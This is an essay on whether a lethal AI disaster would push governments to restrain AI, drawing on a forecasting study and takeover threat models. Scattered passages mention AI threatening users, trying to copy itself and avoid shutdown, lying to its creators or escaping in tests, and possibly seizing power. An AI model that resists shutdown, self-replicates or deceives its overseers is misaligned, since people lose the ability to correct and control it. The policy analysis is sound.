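ChatGPT was the real warning for the campaigner, though it harmed nobody when it appeared. The campaigner had thought for years about whether computers could learn human language, saw that progress was faster than expected, and soon left an unrelated job to start the group. Millions of other people tried the same chatbot and just found it useful or entertaining.

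Near misses are especially easy to dismiss because people can take them as evidence that nothing very bad will happen, even though they can also show that a system is dangerous. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot known as Sydney threatened some of its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so many people treated them as a joke, and Microsoft adjusted the software.

Thousands of deaths would be much harder to laugh off than Sydney's threats, which is a good reason to expect lethality to matter. But people could still disagree about what was to blame, and each explanation would support a different policy. One person might blame a criminal who misused the AI, another the company's poor safeguards, and a third the attempt to build such powerful systems at all.

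### Seven criteria for a warning event

In 2026, researchers who support a halt to AI development proposed seven criteria for judging whether an event would lead governments to restrain AI. They applied the criteria to several possible disasters, including a pandemic that someone used AI to start.

| Criterion | What it requires | An AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible given what we know | Plausible, because AI may help more people make dangerous pathogens |
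| Timely | Enough time remains for prevention to work | Uncertain |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | The harm comes quickly enough for people to notice a change | Yes |
| Unexpected | The event makes people reconsider what they believed | Yes |
| Attributable to AI | People believe AI was involved | Doubtful |
| Apt to cause backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful |

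The researchers also think it matters whether a suitable policy is ready, but they leave this out of their comparisons because it depends little on the type of event.

A high death toll helps mainly with the middle rows of the table. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would make a stronger impression than one that killed 20,000. Governments would probably investigate it more thoroughly, but it would not necessarily be easier to trace to AI.

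### An AI-assisted pandemic

To blame AI for a pandemic, investigators would have to show that someone had made the pathogen deliberately and that AI had made an important difference. Showing that it was made deliberately could be hard, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza came from. Showing that AI made an important difference may be harder, because a pathogen made with help from AI might look no different from one made without it, or from a natural one.

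Company records might help, but AI companies don't keep every conversation for long. They are more likely to keep conversations that their safeguards flagged as dangerous, but safeguards that failed to stop someone from getting help might also have failed to flag the request. A company could also be reluctant to reveal that its product contributed to millions of deaths. If the attacker used a model that runs on private computers, no company would have records.

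Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, the public might want more AI. During a pandemic, doctors and drug companies would probably use it to look for treatments and vaccines. Governments might also want it to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to detect new outbreaks. As Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, AI companies could argue that the disaster made it urgent to build better systems to defend against pandemics. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed.

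These may be good policies, since screening DNA orders could prevent another attack whether or not the attacker used AI. But people who fear that a future AI will escape human control want governments to restrict the development of AI itself, and better defences against pandemics wouldn't do that. After an AI-assisted pandemic, governments could therefore mount a very large emergency response and take useful preventive measures while still leaving companies free to develop AI.

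The pandemic could also use up the time left for prevention. Governments would be busy running hospitals and managing an economic crisis, while AI researchers might be able to keep working almost normally.

### Cyberattacks and armed robots

It could be easier to blame AI for a cyberattack than for a pandemic. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by how fast it works, and AI companies have reported attacks that used their own models. But people who have read about cyberattacks for years may not be surprised by another one, and the natural response is to use AI for defence. If a hostile government were responsible, the public would probably direct most of its anger at that government.

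A cyberattack can make a strong impression without killing anyone. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then stopped pumping. The attack never reached the pipeline's controls, but it led to petrol shortages, panic buying and direct involvement by the White House. A 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours left little lasting impression outside the security field. Differences in news coverage between the two countries may explain part of the contrast, but disruption to daily life probably mattered too.

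Footage of an armed robot hunting someone would be shocking, but armies and police forces have introduced such machines gradually. The public might blame the police or the manufacturer instead of the companies developing advanced AI. Robots can also save soldiers' lives, so seeing them in combat could make voters want their own army to have more of them.

### What forecasters expected

The best numerical evidence on how people would interpret a deadly AI event comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

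Half of the participants were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Their median estimate at the start was 0.10%. The other half were experts concerned about AI, whose median was 25%. Participants also estimated what the risk would be if certain events happened by 2030. They spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour on a few.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, ten minutes | Sceptics, one hour | Concerned, ten minutes | Concerned, one hour |
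|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 0.25% | Not asked | 32% | Not asked |
| AI causes two disasters within three years, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.32% | 1.3% | 37% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 0.25% | 1.0% | 20% | 25% |

The sceptics' estimate was 0.25% for the smaller, single disaster, though an online account of the study gives that figure for a disaster that killed 100,000 people. For the pair of disasters, their estimate was 0.32% after ten minutes' thought and 1.3% after an hour's. Either disaster could also qualify by causing enough damage without killing anyone, so none of these figures isolates the effect of deaths.

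### Why the sceptics' estimates stayed low

A small change in someone's estimate of the risk of extinction doesn't mean that they would be indifferent to the disaster. The disaster would raise their estimate by showing that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, but it might also lower the estimate by making governments act.

Two sceptics could give the same answer while disagreeing completely about how governments would respond. One might decide that the first disaster in the table has revealed a 2.5% risk of extinction but expect governments to remove nine tenths of it, which leaves 0.25%. The other might think the disaster has revealed a risk of only 0.25% and expect governments to do nothing.

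Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics tended to think society would react well if AI showed early signs of harming people. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, considered a limited incident in which an AI sent to book a restaurant table instead tried to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Blake thought this could reduce the overall risk if it caused enough alarm.

The question about two disasters is a worse test of this optimism, because a second disaster would suggest that the response to the first had failed. This may be why the sceptics' estimate rose to 1.3% when they had an hour to think.

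Many sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would kill about one in 80,000 people alive today. Someone could find such a disaster horrifying, demand strict regulation, and still think it was weak evidence that AI could cause extinction.

The concerned group's answers are more direct evidence that some people expect deaths to lead to effective action. After an hour's thought, their median estimate was 17% if the two disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. The researchers later attributed the difference mostly to these participants' expectation that the disasters would make politicians and the public take AI more seriously. But in the ten-minute version, the disasters had raised the same group's estimate to 37%. Each group had only 11 people, so neither figure is very reliable.

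After an hour's thought, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate to 1.0% if evaluators found that AI had dangerous abilities, even if it had never hurt anyone (last row of the table). That is nearly as high as their estimate after the two disasters. Like the regulators who grounded the 737 MAX, they seem to have cared about what an event revealed as well as how much harm it did.

Some critics think no such estimate deserves much trust. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past events, including accidents with mass deaths, are no evidence of whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent AI. If so, the figures measure the participants' opinions, not the actual risk. They are still useful for studying reactions to a disaster, although the participants might react differently to a real one. It would be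 more useful to ask how likely governments would be to adopt particular laws after 100, 10,000 or 1 million deaths.

### The timing problem

A warning event has to happen early enough for the response to work. Suppose governments need a year to agree on and enforce effective limits. If AI becomes too powerful to restrain in 2035, a disaster in 2033 leaves enough time, but one in mid-2034 does not. The actual delay could be much shorter or longer. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, while the first state laws on chatbots took more than a year.

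Perhaps only a very powerful AI could kill enough people to force governments to act. But an AI that could kill a million people on its own initiative might also be able to prevent anyone from shutting it down, so there may be only a narrow range of capability in which an AI could frighten people and still be stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because it would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop.

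There may be a wide range of AI systems that could kill many people but could not seize power, just as many humans are capable of killing a large number of people but hardly any could take over a country. Different AI systems might also fail in different ways. Some people expect AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and military systems to refuse to fight, long before any AI could seize power. A series of such failures might persuade most sceptics even if no single one did.

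A person could also use a fairly weak AI to kill many people. Such a disaster could happen early enough to leave time for prevention, but it would be the easiest to blame on the person instead of the technology. A disaster in which AI acted against everyone's instructions would be much clearer evidence of the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but it might come too late. It is hard to find a scenario that is early, very lethal and clearly the fault of AI.

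People can also get used to small failures. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010, some people thought the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, without provoking the reaction those people expected. If each attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, the public may never see a sudden, dramatic change.

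### Using smaller events

If waiting for a very lethal disaster might mean acting too late, governments would need to act on smaller ones. Political scientists would recognise these as possible policy windows, or opportunities to change policy. Lawyers and draft guidelines were ready before the Chernobyl accident, and the same kind of preparation would be needed for AI disasters.

One forecaster divided the chance that warning shots would prevent an AI catastrophe into four steps: a warning shot happens, people concerned about AI have a good plan, they have enough influence to get governments to adopt it, and the plan works. The forecaster gave the first step a 75% chance. If each of the others had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 9%. Raising the chance of a good plan to 90% would increase this to about 17%, even if the event killed the same number of people.

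Only the 75% is the forecaster's own figure, and the steps may not be independent, since a very deadly event could make it easier to adopt a plan. But the calculation helps explain why campaigners who disagree about the value of warning shots often recommend the same work. They want to explain the danger, draft policies and find supporters in government now, so they are ready if a warning shot occurs.

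Preparation also affects which policy a disaster leads to. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of September 2001, organised by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an opportunity. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban the development of superintelligence. But the example also shows that a prepared group can direct the response at something that had little to do with the disaster. AI companies can prepare too, and their proposals may be simpler, such as more spending on AI for defence.

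Smaller accidents can also help engineers, even if they don't change anyone's politics. Investigators study aircraft crashes so that manufacturers can correct the faults, and some people expect AI to become safer in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this because developers don't understand their systems well enough. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes and redesign the Apollo spacecraft. But when an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, often without finding out why it occurred.

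Officials could take small events more seriously by committing in advance to particular measures if, for example, a developer caught an AI copying itself to computers outside the company's control. It would then be harder for them to dismiss the event as unimportant, and they could act before anyone died. The agreement would need to define its trigger precisely, because a company could otherwise argue that its own case didn't qualify. Officials would also have to keep to the agreement after the event, despite pressure from investors and fear of foreign competitors.
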